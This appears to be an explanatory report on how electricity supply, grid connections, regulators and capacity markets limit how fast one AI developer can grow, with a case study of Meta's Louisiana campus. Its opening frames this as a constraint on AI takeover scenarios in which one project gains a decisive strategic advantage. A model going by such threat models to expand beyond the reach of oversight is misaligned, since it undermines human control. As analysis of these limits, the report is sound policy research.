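# Electricity and grid access as a limit on how fast one AI developer can grow

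## How an AI data center gets its electricity

An AI data center is a building, or a cluster of buildings, full of the specialized chips that train and run AI systems. The largest now draw about a gigawatt (GW) each, roughly what a large nuclear reactor produces, and companies are building sites that will draw twice as much. AI developers do not own most of the power plants, power lines and gas pipelines that supply these sites. How much does the need for electricity limit a single developer's growth, and how fast could that developer expand if utilities and governments refused to help?

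Limits on how fast one AI developer can grow matter for some scenarios of AI takeover, in which one project gets so far ahead that nobody can stop it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls that position a "decisive strategic advantage". Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an openly speculative essay, explores how the leader in AI could reach it without war, by outgrowing everyone else economically. RAND, the American policy research organization, describes two camps on whether such a lead would last. One expects rivals to invest and copy until the gap closes, and the other thinks the leader could entrench itself permanently. On either view, the growth requires physical inputs. Electricity is a difficult one to supply because a gigawatt has to arrive by power line or come from generators on site, whereas chips can be flown in from overseas.

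Cooperation here means everything that others must supply before the computers can run: approvals, grid connections, generating equipment and fuel. It doesn't require goodwill, so it includes a turbine maker selling to the highest bidder and a county board approving a site by one vote.

### From chips to megawatts

Power is the rate at which a site uses electricity at a given moment, measured in watts. Energy is the amount it uses over time, measured in watt-hours. Seattle, for instance, uses about 9 million megawatt-hours a year, which averages to about 1 GW over the year's 8,760 hours. This example comes from *What you need to know about AI data centers*, an overview by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks these sites through satellite images and permits. According to Epoch AI, a data center's average draw is typically 60–80% of its capacity because of idle time and maintenance.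 At 70%, a 1 GW site uses about 6.1 million megawatt-hours a year. But its supplier has to be ready to deliver the full gigawatt, so the limits that matter most for a new site are usually limits on power.

Only part of that power reaches the computers. IT power is the capacity that serves the computing hardware (chips, servers and network switches). Facility power also includes cooling, lighting and electrical losses. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is facility power divided by IT power. Companies usually quote a yearly average, and Google's was 1.09 in 2025. PUE is higher at peak because cooling uses the most power on hot days. Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the big cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for other operators, unless evidence from a particular site suggests otherwise.

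Luke Emberson and Ben Cottier of Epoch AI worked out the other factors in 2025 from the specifications of Nvidia's GB200 servers. Take 400,000 chips rated at 1 kilowatt each, a round number for illustration. The chips alone need 400 megawatts (MW). Processors, storage and networking inside the servers multiply that by 1.53, to 612 MW. Switches and other equipment between the servers add a factor of 1.14, which brings the IT power to 698 MW. A peak PUE of 1.4 then gives 977 MW for the whole facility:

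400 MW × 1.53 × 1.14 × 1.4 ≈ 977 MW

The chips account for only about 40% of the site's power draw. Two accurate figures for the same site can differ widely because one may cover the whole facility and the other only the IT equipment. At a PUE of 1.4, a campus with 1 GW of facility power has about 714 MW of IT power. Company announcements sometimes give the facility figure, and often give the planned total for a campus that is still mostly unbuilt.

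### From the power plant to the server

A transformer at the power plant raises the voltage, because high-voltage lines lose less energy over distance. Transmission lines carry the electricity to a substation beside the data center, where more transformers lower the voltage. Cables carry the electricity from there to the racks, the tall cabinets that hold the servers. One Nvidia rack of 72 chips draws over 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center. Rows of diesel generators stand outside in case the main supply fails.

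Electricity supply and demand on a network must match at every moment. In each region, a balancing authority is responsible for keeping them equal. *Environmental Burden of United States Data Centers in the Artificial Intelligence Era* (2024) covers data centers in 52 such regions. In much of the United States, the balancing authority is a grid operator that also plans new connections, such as PJM in the Mid-Atlantic and part of the Midwest or ERCOT in most of Texas. Elsewhere, it is often a utility.

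A developer in the United States therefore needs a yes from a different set of people at each link of the chain.

| Link | Who must agree | What they decide |
|---|---|---|
| Gas pipeline to a power plant | Pipeline regulator: a federal commission for interstate lines, usually a state agency for lines within a state | Whether and where the pipeline company may build |
| Power plant | Air regulator, usually a state or local agency | How much the plant may emit, and with what controls |
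| Power plant that feeds the grid | Grid operator or utility; in many states also the state utility commission, if a regulated utility builds the plant | Whether the network can absorb its output, and whether customers pay for it |
| Transmission line and substation | Utility, grid operator and often the state utility commission | How much power the site may draw, from what date, and who pays for upgrades |
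| Buildings and backup generators | Local government and air regulator | Zoning, construction, water, and the use of diesel |

Even a site that takes all its electricity from the grid normally needs an air permit, because its backup generators pollute when they run. Plans for one of Anthropic's sites include 238 backup generators. Federal air rules are one reason nobody runs a gigawatt site on diesel for long.

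The division of authority between federal and state regulators is less settled than the table suggests. Energy Trends Watch's *FERC Issues Order Clarifying Data Center and Large Load Interconnection Procedures* notes that regulating a large load, meaning a single very big customer, involves local, state and federal bodies. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees interstate transmission and the connection of power plants to it, while states keep exclusive authority over retail terms, as Foley & Lardner's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM* explains. A data center that buys electricity is a retail customer, so its connection has traditionally been a state matter.

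In October 2025 the Department of Energy asserted that FERC could also regulate large loads that connect directly to interstate transmission. Its proposal covered facilities of 20 MW or more and would have charged them the full cost of the network upgrades they require, according to the law firm White & Case. In June 2026 FERC ordered six regional grid operators to justify their existing rules within 60 days or face changes for large loads, according to the Washington Examiner's *Regulators order transmission rules overhaul to support data center boom*. The orders did not cover ERCOT, whose network is largely separate from the rest of the country's and mostly outside FERC's jurisdiction.

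### Four ways to supply a site

With a grid-only supply, the utility delivers all the electricity and diesel generators cover outages. The developer doesn't have to buy turbines or find gas, but it must wait for a grid connection. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) describes grid connection points as the bottleneck that has pushed AI companies toward generating their own power, typically with natural gas.

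A data center can also combine grid power with its own permanent power plant. The plant sits behind the meter, on the customer's side of the point where the grid measures delivery. The developer can then ask the utility for fewer megawatts, or run the plant when the grid is short of power. But the developer also has to secure fuel and an air permit for the plant.

Bridge power is on-site generation that runs the computers until the data center is connected to the grid. It often becomes backup power afterward. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, followed this plan, starting with gas generation and adding a grid connection to scale up. The developer still needs about as many approvals, including the utility's agreement, but can earn money from the chips while waiting for it.

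An off-grid site has no grid connection, so it doesn't need the agreement of the utility or the grid operator. It still needs the agreement of the air regulator, the local government, the equipment makers and, for a gas plant, the pipeline company. It also has to own enough spare generators to keep running when one breaks down, because it can't draw backup power from the grid.

It is hard to say how common off-grid sites will become. Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers* (2026) found that the largest proposals of early 2026 still feature fully off-grid generation, although combinations of grid and on-site power are increasing overall. Epoch AI, whose database covers sites already under construction or in operation, expects that even a data center with its own plant will almost always join the grid eventually. If that holds, most on-site generation only delays the need for the utility.

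### The largest sites today

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists three sites well ahead of the rest as of November. New Carlisle in Indiana, which Amazon owns and Anthropic uses, has about 1,037 MW of IT power. Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) owns, has about 946 MW. Stargate Abilene, which Oracle owns and OpenAI uses, has about 824 MW. The largest planned sites are even larger.

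| Site | Owner | Users | Planned IT power | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairwater Wisconsin | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft | 2,263 MW | 2028 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | Anthropic | 1,925 MW | 2028 |
| Stargate New Mexico | Oracle | OpenAI | 1,750 MW | 2028 |
| Hyperion, Louisiana | Meta | Meta | 1,632 MW | 2028 |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | Anthropic, Cursor, SpaceXAI | 1,531 MW | 2027 |

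As the columns for owners and users show, Anthropic and OpenAI run much of their computing on sites that belong to other companies, so they have to cooperate with the owners of those sites before any utility is involved.

These figures are estimates. Epoch AI's analysts often count the cooling units and fans in satellite pictures, infer how much heat the equipment can remove, and work back to the IT power. When they know the number and type of chips, they use the conversion above, which is more reliable. They expect about 80% of their estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For New Carlisle, that range is about 740 to 1,450 MW, so the order of the top three could easily be wrong. Better data will take time, because the US Energy Information Administration only proposed an annual survey of data centers of 1 MW or more on November 27, 2026, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA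 Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026).

Even the largest AI data center uses a small share of the power that AI uses worldwide. Yafah Edelman and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that the world's AI chips would have needed about 30 GW at the end of 2025, close to New York State's peak demand of 31 GW. They multiplied the number of each chip that the major manufacturers had sold by its rated power, then multiplied the total by 2.5 to account for the rest of the power that data centers use. This is an upper limit on consumption because it assumes that every chip runs at full power at the same time.

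Planned capacity is far larger. *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) reports that the International Energy Agency counts 93 large "AI factories" with a projected capacity of around 50 GW. *How AI is powered* (Better Data Center Project, 2026) gives 177 GW of planned gas capacity dedicated to data centers in the US, about six times the world's entire AI capacity at the end of 2025. Planning a power plant costs much less than building one, and it would be surprising if all of this got built.

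### How fast the largest site grows

In August 2024 the largest AI data center had 237 MW of IT power. By June 2026 the record was 946 MW, four times as much. Axel Campos and Ben Cottier of Epoch AI fitted a curve to the records in that period and found growth of 2.3 times a year, or a doubling every ten months, with a 90% confidence interval of 8 to 13 months. The fit uses six data points, two of which are from New Carlisle breaking its own record. When they varied the dates and sizes to reflect measurement error, they got growth rates from 1.5 to 2.9 times a year.

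The planned sites suggest a possible slowdown. New Carlisle and Colossus 2 roughly follow the trend into early 2027, but the three record-setting sites that Campos and Cottier expected for 2028 reach only about half of what the trend predicts. The shortfall may reflect sites missing from the database rather than limits on electricity. The database includes a planned site only once construction has started, and a fast builder could break ground in 2027 and still set the record in 2028. Campos and Cottier think they have found most of the record-holders through 2028, but they still call the evidence for a slowdown weak.

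Computing capacity grows faster than power. The record computing capacity for a single site doubles every seven months, or grows about 3.3 times a year, according to Epoch AI. Most of the difference comes from better chips, whose energy efficiency improves by roughly 40% a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. A developer that could not get more power would therefore still gain computing capacity, as long as it could keep replacing old chips with new ones.

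Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) estimates that it takes between 1 and 3.6 years to get from the start of construction to 1 GW of facility power, measured from the first visible land clearing or construction. Time to power, counted from the decision to build, is longer because it includes the time a developer spends beforehand on land, permits and a place in the queue for a grid connection.

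The range also included forecasts, some of them optimistic. In November 2025 Epoch AI expected five sites to pass 1 GW of facility power by the following July. At a PUE of 1.2, New Carlisle reached 1 GW in March 2026 instead of January. Colossus 2 had passed it by June instead of February, so xAI's build took about sixteen months rather than the projected twelve. Abilene, due in July, had enough IT power by November 2026 to pass 1 GW at a PUE of 1.4. Microsoft's site near Atlanta, due in March and always a borderline case, had 636 MW of IT power in late November, too little at either PUE. Meta's Prometheus in Ohio, due in May, was by then still not among the five largest sites, the smallest of which had 473 MW of IT power. Some of the apparent delay may be measurement error, since Epoch AI revises its estimates as new images and permits come in.

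## What a gigawatt costs, and whom an AI developer can outbid

AI developers have more money to spend than almost any other electricity buyer, so they could try to get power sooner by paying more for it. Whether that works depends on how much they can afford and whether the power is for sale.

### A year of electricity and a year of chips

A load of 1 GW running constantly uses 8.76 million megawatt-hours (MWh) a year, or 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh). At an illustrative price of $60 per MWh, the bill comes to about half a billion dollars:

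1 GW × 8,760 hours × $60 per MWh ≈ $526 million

The computers cost far more. In November 2025 Epoch AI put the typical capital cost at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, with $30 billion for computing hardware and $14 billion for everything else, such as buildings, cooling and land. To compare that with a yearly bill, economists use a capital recovery factor. This is the fraction of the purchase price that the owner must earn each year to get the money back, with a return, over the equipment's life. Epoch AI's cost model uses 0.24 for servers and networking and 0.13 for the facility. Applied to the 2025 estimate, those factors give:

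$30 billion × 0.24 + $14 billion × 0.13 ≈ $9.0 billion a year

Electricity at $526 million is then about 5.5% of the combined cost.

A newer estimate, from May 2026, is somewhat lower. Amelia Michael and Ben Cottier calculated that a typical site needs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Capital and running costs together come to $8.5 billion a year. The model uses an electricity price of $83.40 per MWh, an average of industrial prices weighted toward the states with the most data center projects, and assumes a PUE of 1.14 and computers that draw 71% of their capacity on average. On these assumptions, the site uses about 7.1 TWh a year and pays $591 million for it, or 7% of the total annual cost.

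On-site power usually costs more than grid power. *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) puts the cost of a power plant for an off-grid site at about $5 billion per gigawatt of IT power. With the 0.13 factor, that is $650 million a year, or $65 per MWh before the cost of gas. The $65 rises to $120 if the owner has to recover the plant's cost as quickly as the servers' cost, perhaps because the plant will stand idle once a grid connection arrives. A fair range for the total cost of on-site power therefore seems to be two to three times the $60 grid price.

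The table below varies these assumptions for 1 GW of IT power running constantly. In Epoch AI's model, the site costs about $7.9 billion a year, excluding electricity. The longer the hardware lasts, the lower this annual cost is.

| Case | Electricity per year | Share of total cost |
|---|---|---|
| $60 per MWh, PUE 1.14 | $0.60 billion | 7% |
| $60 per MWh, PUE 1.4 | $0.74 billion | 9% |
| $120 per MWh, PUE 1.14 | $1.20 billion | 13% |
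| $180 per MWh, PUE 1.14 | $1.80 billion | 19% |
| $60 per MWh, PUE 1.14, hardware lasts 3 years | $0.60 billion | 5% |
| $60 per MWh, PUE 1.14, hardware lasts 7 years | $0.60 billion | 9% |
| $180 per MWh, PUE 1.4, hardware lasts 7 years | $2.21 billion | 26% |

A shorter hardware life makes electricity a smaller share of the total cost, because the owner has to recover the price of the chips faster. Crooked Timber's *AI Electricity use* (2026) assumes that electricity makes up a quarter of the cost of serving OpenAI's customers. In the table, the share gets that high only in the last row, where every assumption is at its least favorable.

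Delay costs a developer much more than expensive electricity does. A finished site that sits idle for a month wastes about $630 million of annualized capital, more than the cost of a year of constant power at $60 per MWh. Dwarkesh Patel and Romeo Dean conclude in *Thoughts on the AI buildout* (2025) that a developer choosing an energy source should consider lead time first and electricity price last. They estimate that power generation makes up about 7% of a data center's cost and think that doubling that expense could easily be worthwhile if the power came sooner.

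### What a gigawatt earns

Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel estimated in *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (2025) that an AI cloud, a company that rents out chips, can take in $10–12 billion a year per gigawatt. Nine months later, Holbrook and colleagues put the figure for developers of the most advanced models at up to $100 billion, with gross margins above 90%. This revenue comes from inference, which means running a finished model for customers. Both estimates come from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on chips and power to investors and the industry. The firm benefits when clients think the build-out deserves close attention, although they also pay it to be accurate.

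The cloud figure looks sound because it is a little above the $8.5 billion a year that a gigawatt costs in Epoch AI's model, which is about where rental prices would be expected to settle. The $100 billion figure is harder to reconcile with what the labs have reported. According to Patel and Dean, OpenAI and Anthropic were on track for a combined $20 billion of revenue in 2025 with access to about 3 GW, or roughly $7 billion per gigawatt.

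This average is not a fair test of the higher figure because it includes capacity that trains new models or serves free users. OpenAI's accounts allow a closer comparison. Its cost of revenue, which Crooked Timber treats as the cost of the data centers that answer queries, was about $8 billion. At $8.5–12 billion per gigawatt-year, that pays for 0.7 to 0.9 GW. If these accounts cover 2025, inference would have brought in only $21–30 billion per gigawatt, even if OpenAI had earned the entire $20 billion and Anthropic none of it.

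Revenue has grown quickly since then, so the 2025 numbers don't refute a claim about September 2026. But the two labs' average annual revenue per gigawatt would have had to rise fifteenfold to reach $100 billion. Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips in the world needed about 30 GW at the end of 2025. At $100 billion per gigawatt, they would bring in $3 trillion a year, compared with the roughly $400 billion that Google and Meta together make from advertising.

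So $100 billion is probably what a developer short of chips could earn from the best use of its next gigawatt, rather than what a typical gigawatt earns. The next gigawatt's earnings are what matter for bidding. The advantage would shrink as more capacity came online and the price of inference fell.

### What other buyers can afford

With a PUE of 1.14, 1 GW of IT power running constantly uses about 10 TWh a year. An AI cloud that earns $10–12 billion a year and spends $7.9 billion on everything except electricity has $2.1–4.1 billion left for electricity, so it would break even paying $210–410 per MWh. Once it owns the chips, their price no longer affects whether it should run them, and paying about $1,000 per MWh would be better than switching them off. A developer that really earned $100 billion a year at a 90% margin could pay around $9,000 per MWh.

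The average lab of 2025, by contrast, had revenue of $7 billion per gigawatt. That doesn't cover even the non-electric costs, so investors funded whatever the lab bid for power. Its bids could fall quickly if those investors lost confidence.

An aluminum smelter uses about 14 MWh to make a tonne of metal. If the metal sells for $3,000 a tonne, the smelter earns about $214 in revenue per MWh, and it has to buy alumina and carbon and pay its workers out of that. It cannot match even the cloud company's lower bid. Most other factories use less electricity per dollar of output and could pay more than a smelter, but few would stay where power cost several times the current industrial average. Cryptocurrency miners are the easiest buyers to outbid because they switch off when prices rise.

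It is harder to say whether an AI developer can outbid households. They paid roughly $170 per MWh in the United States in 2025, including the cost of local wires, and most would pay far more to keep the heating and the refrigerator running. A household can therefore outbid a data center for its first few kilowatt-hours. But households cannot comfortably pay twice as much for all their electricity, and because their members vote, raising their bills may provoke political opposition.

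AI developers have plenty of electricity to bid for. Data centers use only about 5% of US electricity, and AI-focused ones probably use around 2%, according to Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* If power went to the highest bidder, a single developer could easily afford to buy several gigawatts from other users.

### The capacity auction in PJM

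PJM's market is the best place to see data centers competing with everyone else for the same supply. PJM buys firm capacity separately from energy, normally three years ahead. It pays power plant owners to promise that their plants will be available when demand is highest. PJM forecasts peak demand and draws up a demand curve, and owners then offer capacity at the lowest price they will accept. PJM accepts the cheapest offers first and pays every accepted plant the same price, as Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Accepts PJM Capacity Market Price Collar Extension* (2026) explains.

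The prices below come from the State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026). The last column converts them into the yearly cost of a gigawatt of capacity.

| Delivery year | Price per MW-day | At the price cap? | Cost per GW-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | No | $11 million |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | No | $99 million |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | Yes | $120 million |
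| 2027/28 | $333.44 | Yes | $122 million |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | Yes | $119 million |

The cap came from a settlement with Pennsylvania's governor, who filed a complaint against PJM in December 2024. The settlement, reached a month later, limited prices for two auctions, and FERC has since extended the limit through the 2029/30 delivery year. According to Power Magazine's *PJM's 2028/2029 Capacity Auction Falls Short of Reliability Standard*, PJM's simulation of the July 2026 auction without the cap gave a price of $554.72. Total charges would have been $29.7 billion instead of $16.4 billion.

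An AI developer can absorb these prices easily. The elevenfold rise since 2024/25 adds about $108 million a year to the cost of a gigawatt, or 1.3% of the $8.5 billion total. Residents notice the rise more. *Full of Cold Air* (Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) reports that power bills in the region have gone up by about 20%.

Joseph Bowring, who heads PJM's independent market monitor, attributes $29.4 billion of the $63.6 billion in charges from the last four capacity auctions to data centers, according to Utility Dive's *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (2026). Most of the effect comes from data centers that nobody has built yet. The monitor's analysis of an earlier auction found that forecasts of future data centers raised the price by 61%, while existing and committed ones raised it by 4%, according to the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Watchdog*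 (2026).

Boswall and colleagues mainly blame PJM, whose modeling errors they think cost residents $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. ITIF's *Five Concerns About AI Data Centers, and What to Do About Them* (2026) points out that similar growth in data centers has not produced similar price increases in other regions. These explanations are more compatible than their proponents suggest. Data centers raise everyone's capacity costs in PJM because PJM buys capacity for everyone at a single price, based on a forecast that includes projects that may never be built.

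For the same reason, a data center cannot outbid other customers in the auction, even if it is willing to pay $1,000 per MWh. When supply runs short, the whole region has thinner reserves, and no customer loses its share to a richer one. The July auction fell 6,831 MW short of PJM's reliability requirement (PJM, 2026), leaving a reserve margin of 14.7% against a target of 20.6%.

High prices haven't brought much new supply either. Only 525 MW of the capacity that PJM bought in July came from new plants or upgrades to old ones. PJM's chief operating officer, Stu Bressler, defended the cap by saying that developers might not be able to build fast enough to benefit from a higher price.

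### Buying from existing plants

A developer can also buy electricity directly from the owner of a power plant. In June 2025 Amazon agreed to buy up to 1,920 MW from Talen Energy's Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania through 2042. That month Meta agreed to buy the output of Constellation's Clinton nuclear plant in Illinois, about 1.1 GW, for twenty years from 2027. Clinton will keep supplying the grid, so Meta's contract changes who pays for the plant more than who gets the electricity.

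Regulators are more cautious about deals that take a plant's output off the network. In November 2024 FERC rejected an agreement that would have let Amazon draw more power directly from Susquehanna. It later directed PJM to write transparent rules for data centers beside power plants. Texas law now requires a state review before certain existing plants can supply a data center in this way. Texas regulators had approved two such arrangements by May 2026, including one between a 1,099 MW gas plant and a 760 MW data center in Freestone County. In both cases, according to Holbrook and colleagues, ERCOT can require the plant to return its full output to the grid within 30 minutes, and the data center must then cut its consumption or switch to backup.

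These deals are the closest a developer comes to outbidding its neighbors. Under the Texas deals, the neighbors still have priority when power is scarce.

Data centers have often replaced heavy industry, but mostly after the industry had gone. The first data center that Google operated was across from a former aluminum plant, and the big cloud companies often reuse the electrical equipment of old steel mills and car factories, according to Patel and Dean. Century Aluminum shut its smelter in Hawesville, Kentucky, in 2022 because of high energy prices, and TeraWulf, a data center company, bought the site in 2026. The sale probably ends any chance that the smelter will make aluminum again, but TeraWulf didn't take power from a working plant, since the smelter had been idle for more than three years. The supply of abandoned sites with large grid connections is limited, and few of those connections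 come close to a gigawatt.

### Why a higher bid does not buy a connection

Regulated utilities don't sell grid connections to the highest bidder. A state commission approves their rates, and they generally have to treat similar customers alike. A developer willing to pay ten times the approved rate still needs the same engineering study as other customers and waits for the same transformers.

Joining the queue used to cost very little, so developers filed speculative requests with several utilities at once. In mid-2024 the utility AEP Ohio had requests for 35 GW, and 68% of them came from projects that didn't control any land, according to Pandey and colleagues. By then AEP Ohio had stopped signing new data center contracts in the center of the state, so a newcomer couldn't have got one there at any price.

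Ohio's utility commission replaced the freeze in July 2025 with a large-load tariff, a set of rates and conditions for very big customers. A new data center above 25 MW must pay for at least 85% of the power it reserves, even if it uses less, for up to 12 years. Requests to AEP Ohio then fell to about 13 GW. Such tariffs suit a serious AI developer rather well, because the minimum payments are small compared with the cost of its chips and they deter speculators who would otherwise be ahead of it in the queue.

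Higher bills have also turned data centers into a political issue. On March 4, 2026, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies promised at the White House to protect consumers from price increases caused by their data centers. The promise costs them little, because power makes up at most 7.6% of a data center's capital spending, according to McKinsey figures in Axios' *When (any) price is right* (2026). But Bowring says the companies cannot keep the promise under PJM's current rules, because everyone pays the same capacity price. He wants data centers to contract for their own generation, with a separate auction for those that can't, as Utility Dive reported.

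PJM spent the second half of 2026 trying to arrange something along these lines. It proposed a one-time "backstop" purchase of new capacity on contracts of up to 15 years, at an average price of no more than $555 per MW-day, according to the American Public Power Association. An analyst at BNP Paribas doubted that this ceiling would be enough on its own to get new combined-cycle gas plants built, since they cost about $3,000 per kilowatt. With the 0.13 factor, such a plant needs roughly $390 million a year per gigawatt, and $555 per MW-day yields about $203 million. An AI developer could cover the difference for around 2% of its yearly costs, even if the plant earned nothing from selling energy.

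FERC approved only part of the plan in September because of concerns about how PJM would divide the costs, and PJM postponed the purchase (Howland, *FERC chair slams PJM 'mess'*, 2026). In October FERC also rejected most of a plan to cut off large loads that hadn't brought new generation to match their demand, partly because it intruded on the states' authority (Howland, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*, 2026). Utilities then lowered their forecasts of large loads, and by November the backstop purchase could have been as small as 630 MW, down from 6,800 MW (Howland, *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*, 2026). So large a drop within months suggests that Bowring was right to distrust the forecasts.

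Counties in Georgia, Indiana and elsewhere have declared moratoria that stop new data center applications for months at a time. In July 2026 the credit rating agency Morningstar DBRS warned that states were also considering moratoria, and that opposition had already led to the cancellation of some major projects.

Developers can sometimes overturn a local refusal by suing. In September 2025 the board of Saline Township, Michigan, refused to rezone farmland for a data center of more than a gigawatt. The developer, Related Digital, sued, and within weeks the township settled and let the project go ahead. The project later became one of OpenAI's Stargate sites. Money probably helped, since a small township can't afford a long lawsuit against a company of that size. But even after a lawsuit removes the local obstacle, the developer still needs a utility that can deliver the power.

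The PJM dispute was still unresolved in early December 2026. The price cap remained in force, and PJM was due to hold its next capacity auction that month. Consumer advocates and the market monitor had asked PJM to delay the auction until it had removed data centers from the forecast (Howland, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*, 2026). They argued that going ahead could cost consumers billions of dollars unnecessarily.

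## Meta in Louisiana and Anthropic in Indiana: power from a willing utility

Entergy Louisiana, the state's largest utility, wanted Meta as a customer, and most of its regulators wanted the data center too. They let Entergy skip competitive bidding and voted two months early. Even so, the first power plants for Meta's Hyperion campus will open about four years after Entergy applied to build them. Amazon had a gigawatt running for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, about 17 months after breaking ground.

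### How a commission approves plants for one customer

A regulated utility needs permission to build a power plant and add the cost to its customers' bills. In Louisiana, it must persuade five elected commissioners that the plant is in the public interest. Normally it must also invite bids from other power producers to show that nothing cheaper is available. Consumer groups and industrial customers can join the case and question witnesses at a hearing that works much like a trial. An administrative law judge then recommends a decision, and the commissioners vote.

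If regulators approve the plant, customers pay for it through their rates over decades, and the utility earns a profit on what it invested. Arbaje (2026), in *Meta Hides Data Center Info*, puts Entergy's authorized profit at about 9.7%. Arbaje works for the Union of Concerned Scientists, which opposes the plants, but a utility that earns money by building does have good reason to welcome a customer who needs a lot built.

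Entergy applied on October 30, 2024, before Meta had announced the project. It proposed three combined-cycle gas plants of 754 MW each, at a cost of $3.2 billion, according to S&P Global (2024). It also asked to build them itself without taking bids. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2025) and the Alliance for Affordable Energy, a Louisiana consumer group, urged the commission to refuse that exemption. Larry Hand, Entergy's vice president of regulatory affairs, later told the commissioners that meeting Meta's timeline required speed.

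In July 2025 Entergy reached a settlement with some of the other parties, and the commission's staff, Walmart, the Sierra Club and a renewable energy association joined Entergy Louisiana's *Joint Motion for Approval of Settlement Pursuant to Rule 57* (2025). Entergy then asked for a vote in August instead of October, before the judge had made a recommendation. The Louisiana Public Service Commission's *August 20 2025 Minutes* (2025) record that the commissioners used Rule 57 to take up the case themselves and approved the plants that day by four votes to one.

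The approval took less than ten months, but construction takes much longer. Entergy broke ground in December 2025 on two of the plants, the Franklin Farms Power Station beside the campus, and expects them to run in late 2028. The third, at Entergy's Waterford site near New Orleans, should follow by the end of 2029, according to *Entergy Louisiana gains regulatory approval for massive Meta power project* (Muller, 2025). Voting in August saved two months out of a timeline of more than four years, and skipping the bids probably saved more.

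### The gas supply

The plants also need fuel. In November 2025 the pipeline company Energy Transfer agreed to carry 250,000 MMBtu (million British thermal units) of gas a day for Entergy from February 2028 to January 2048, according to Bloomberg's *Entergy, Energy Transfer Sign Gas Supply Agreement in Louisiana* (2025). A modern combined-cycle plant burns roughly 6.4 MMBtu per megawatt-hour, so the daily volume supports about:

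250,000 ÷ 24 hours ÷ 6.4 ≈ 1,630 MW

That is slightly more than both Franklin Farms plants need to run at full output. The gas will arrive through the Franklin Farms lateral, a 12-mile branch from Energy Transfer's Tiger Pipeline. Entergy, which has an option to expand deliveries, says the lateral can carry up to a billion cubic feet a day, about four times the contracted volume.

Energy Transfer made its federal filing for the lateral in July 2026, 19 months before service is due to begin. The twelve-mile pipeline will have taken 27 months from the agreement with Entergy to the start of service. If the schedule holds, gas will reach the site several months before Entergy expects to finish the plants, so the pipeline should not delay them and there will be time to test them.

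### Seven more plants

On March 27, 2026, Meta and Entergy announced an agreement for seven more gas plants, bringing the total to ten. The ten plants would have a combined capacity of 7.5 GW and expand Louisiana's generating capacity by more than 30% (Blum, 2026, *Meta orders 10 gas-fired power plants for its Hyperion AI campus*). By July, Meta had raised its planned investment from $10 billion to $50 billion and the size of the campus to 5 GW (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Meta reaches $50 billion investment in 5-gigawatt Louisiana data center*).

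Four of the new plants would be near the campus and three in Pointe Coupee Parish, beside the existing Big Cajun power station. Entergy also wants three battery projects and more than 250 miles of high-voltage lines (Mckendry, 2026, *Two hearings stand between Meta and its power buildout*). The lateral pipeline is large enough for all six plants near the campus, but Entergy acknowledges that the Pointe Coupee plants will probably need new pipelines.

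Waiting has made the plants more expensive. In 2024 Entergy expected to pay about $1,400 per kilowatt for the first three. The seven new ones would cost $12.9 billion, or about $2,450 per kilowatt. The estimate for the whole first phase also rose in May 2026, from $3.9 billion to $4.4 billion. In November, *Entergy's Meta gas plant costs soar* (Hawkins, 2026) reported that one of the plants under construction was over its original budget.

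Epoch AI projects 1,632 MW of IT power at Hyperion in 2028, far less than 5 GW. At a PUE of 1.2 to 1.4, the whole facility would need 1,960 to 2,280 MW, close to the 2.2 GW that Meta told regulators it might need before the expansion. The two figures seem to describe the same first phase. In November 2025 Epoch AI expected the first part of the campus to open in January 2028. If it does, Entergy will have to supply it from existing plants for most of a year.

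In December 2025, after the first case, the commission adopted the "Lightning Directive", a fast-track procedure for data centers that doesn't require Entergy to prove that the new plants are the cheapest option. Entergy applied in April 2026, the hearing began in October, and the commissioners plan to vote on December 16. Opponents sued over the directive in November, according to WBRZ's *Lawsuit challenges Louisiana PSC fast-track rule for AI data centers* (2026). On December 2, Hawkins (2026) reported in *Groups ask judge to halt Louisiana PSC vote* that they had asked a judge to stop the vote, arguing that the commission had adopted the procedure without telling the public.

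### Who pays if Meta leaves

Meta's first contract lasts 15 years, with up to three extensions of five years each. Lane Sisung, a consultant to the commission, said that Meta was covering the full cost of the three plants, but that is true only while the contract lasts. The minimum payments cover each year's costs, and the plants are depreciated over 30 years. If Entergy recovers the $3.2 billion in equal yearly amounts, about $1.6 billion will still be unrecovered when the first term ends.

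Hand described the plants as a gift from Meta that could then replace Entergy's aging ones, according to BIZ Magazine. On these numbers, Meta would have paid for only about half of their cost. Customers might still want the plants if they needed the capacity by then. They would be worse off if Meta left early, because the termination fee doesn't cover the full cost. Entergy and the commission's staff tried and failed to get Meta to cover the rest, according to S&P Global's *Louisiana regulators approve new Entergy infrastructure for $10 bil Meta data center* (2025).

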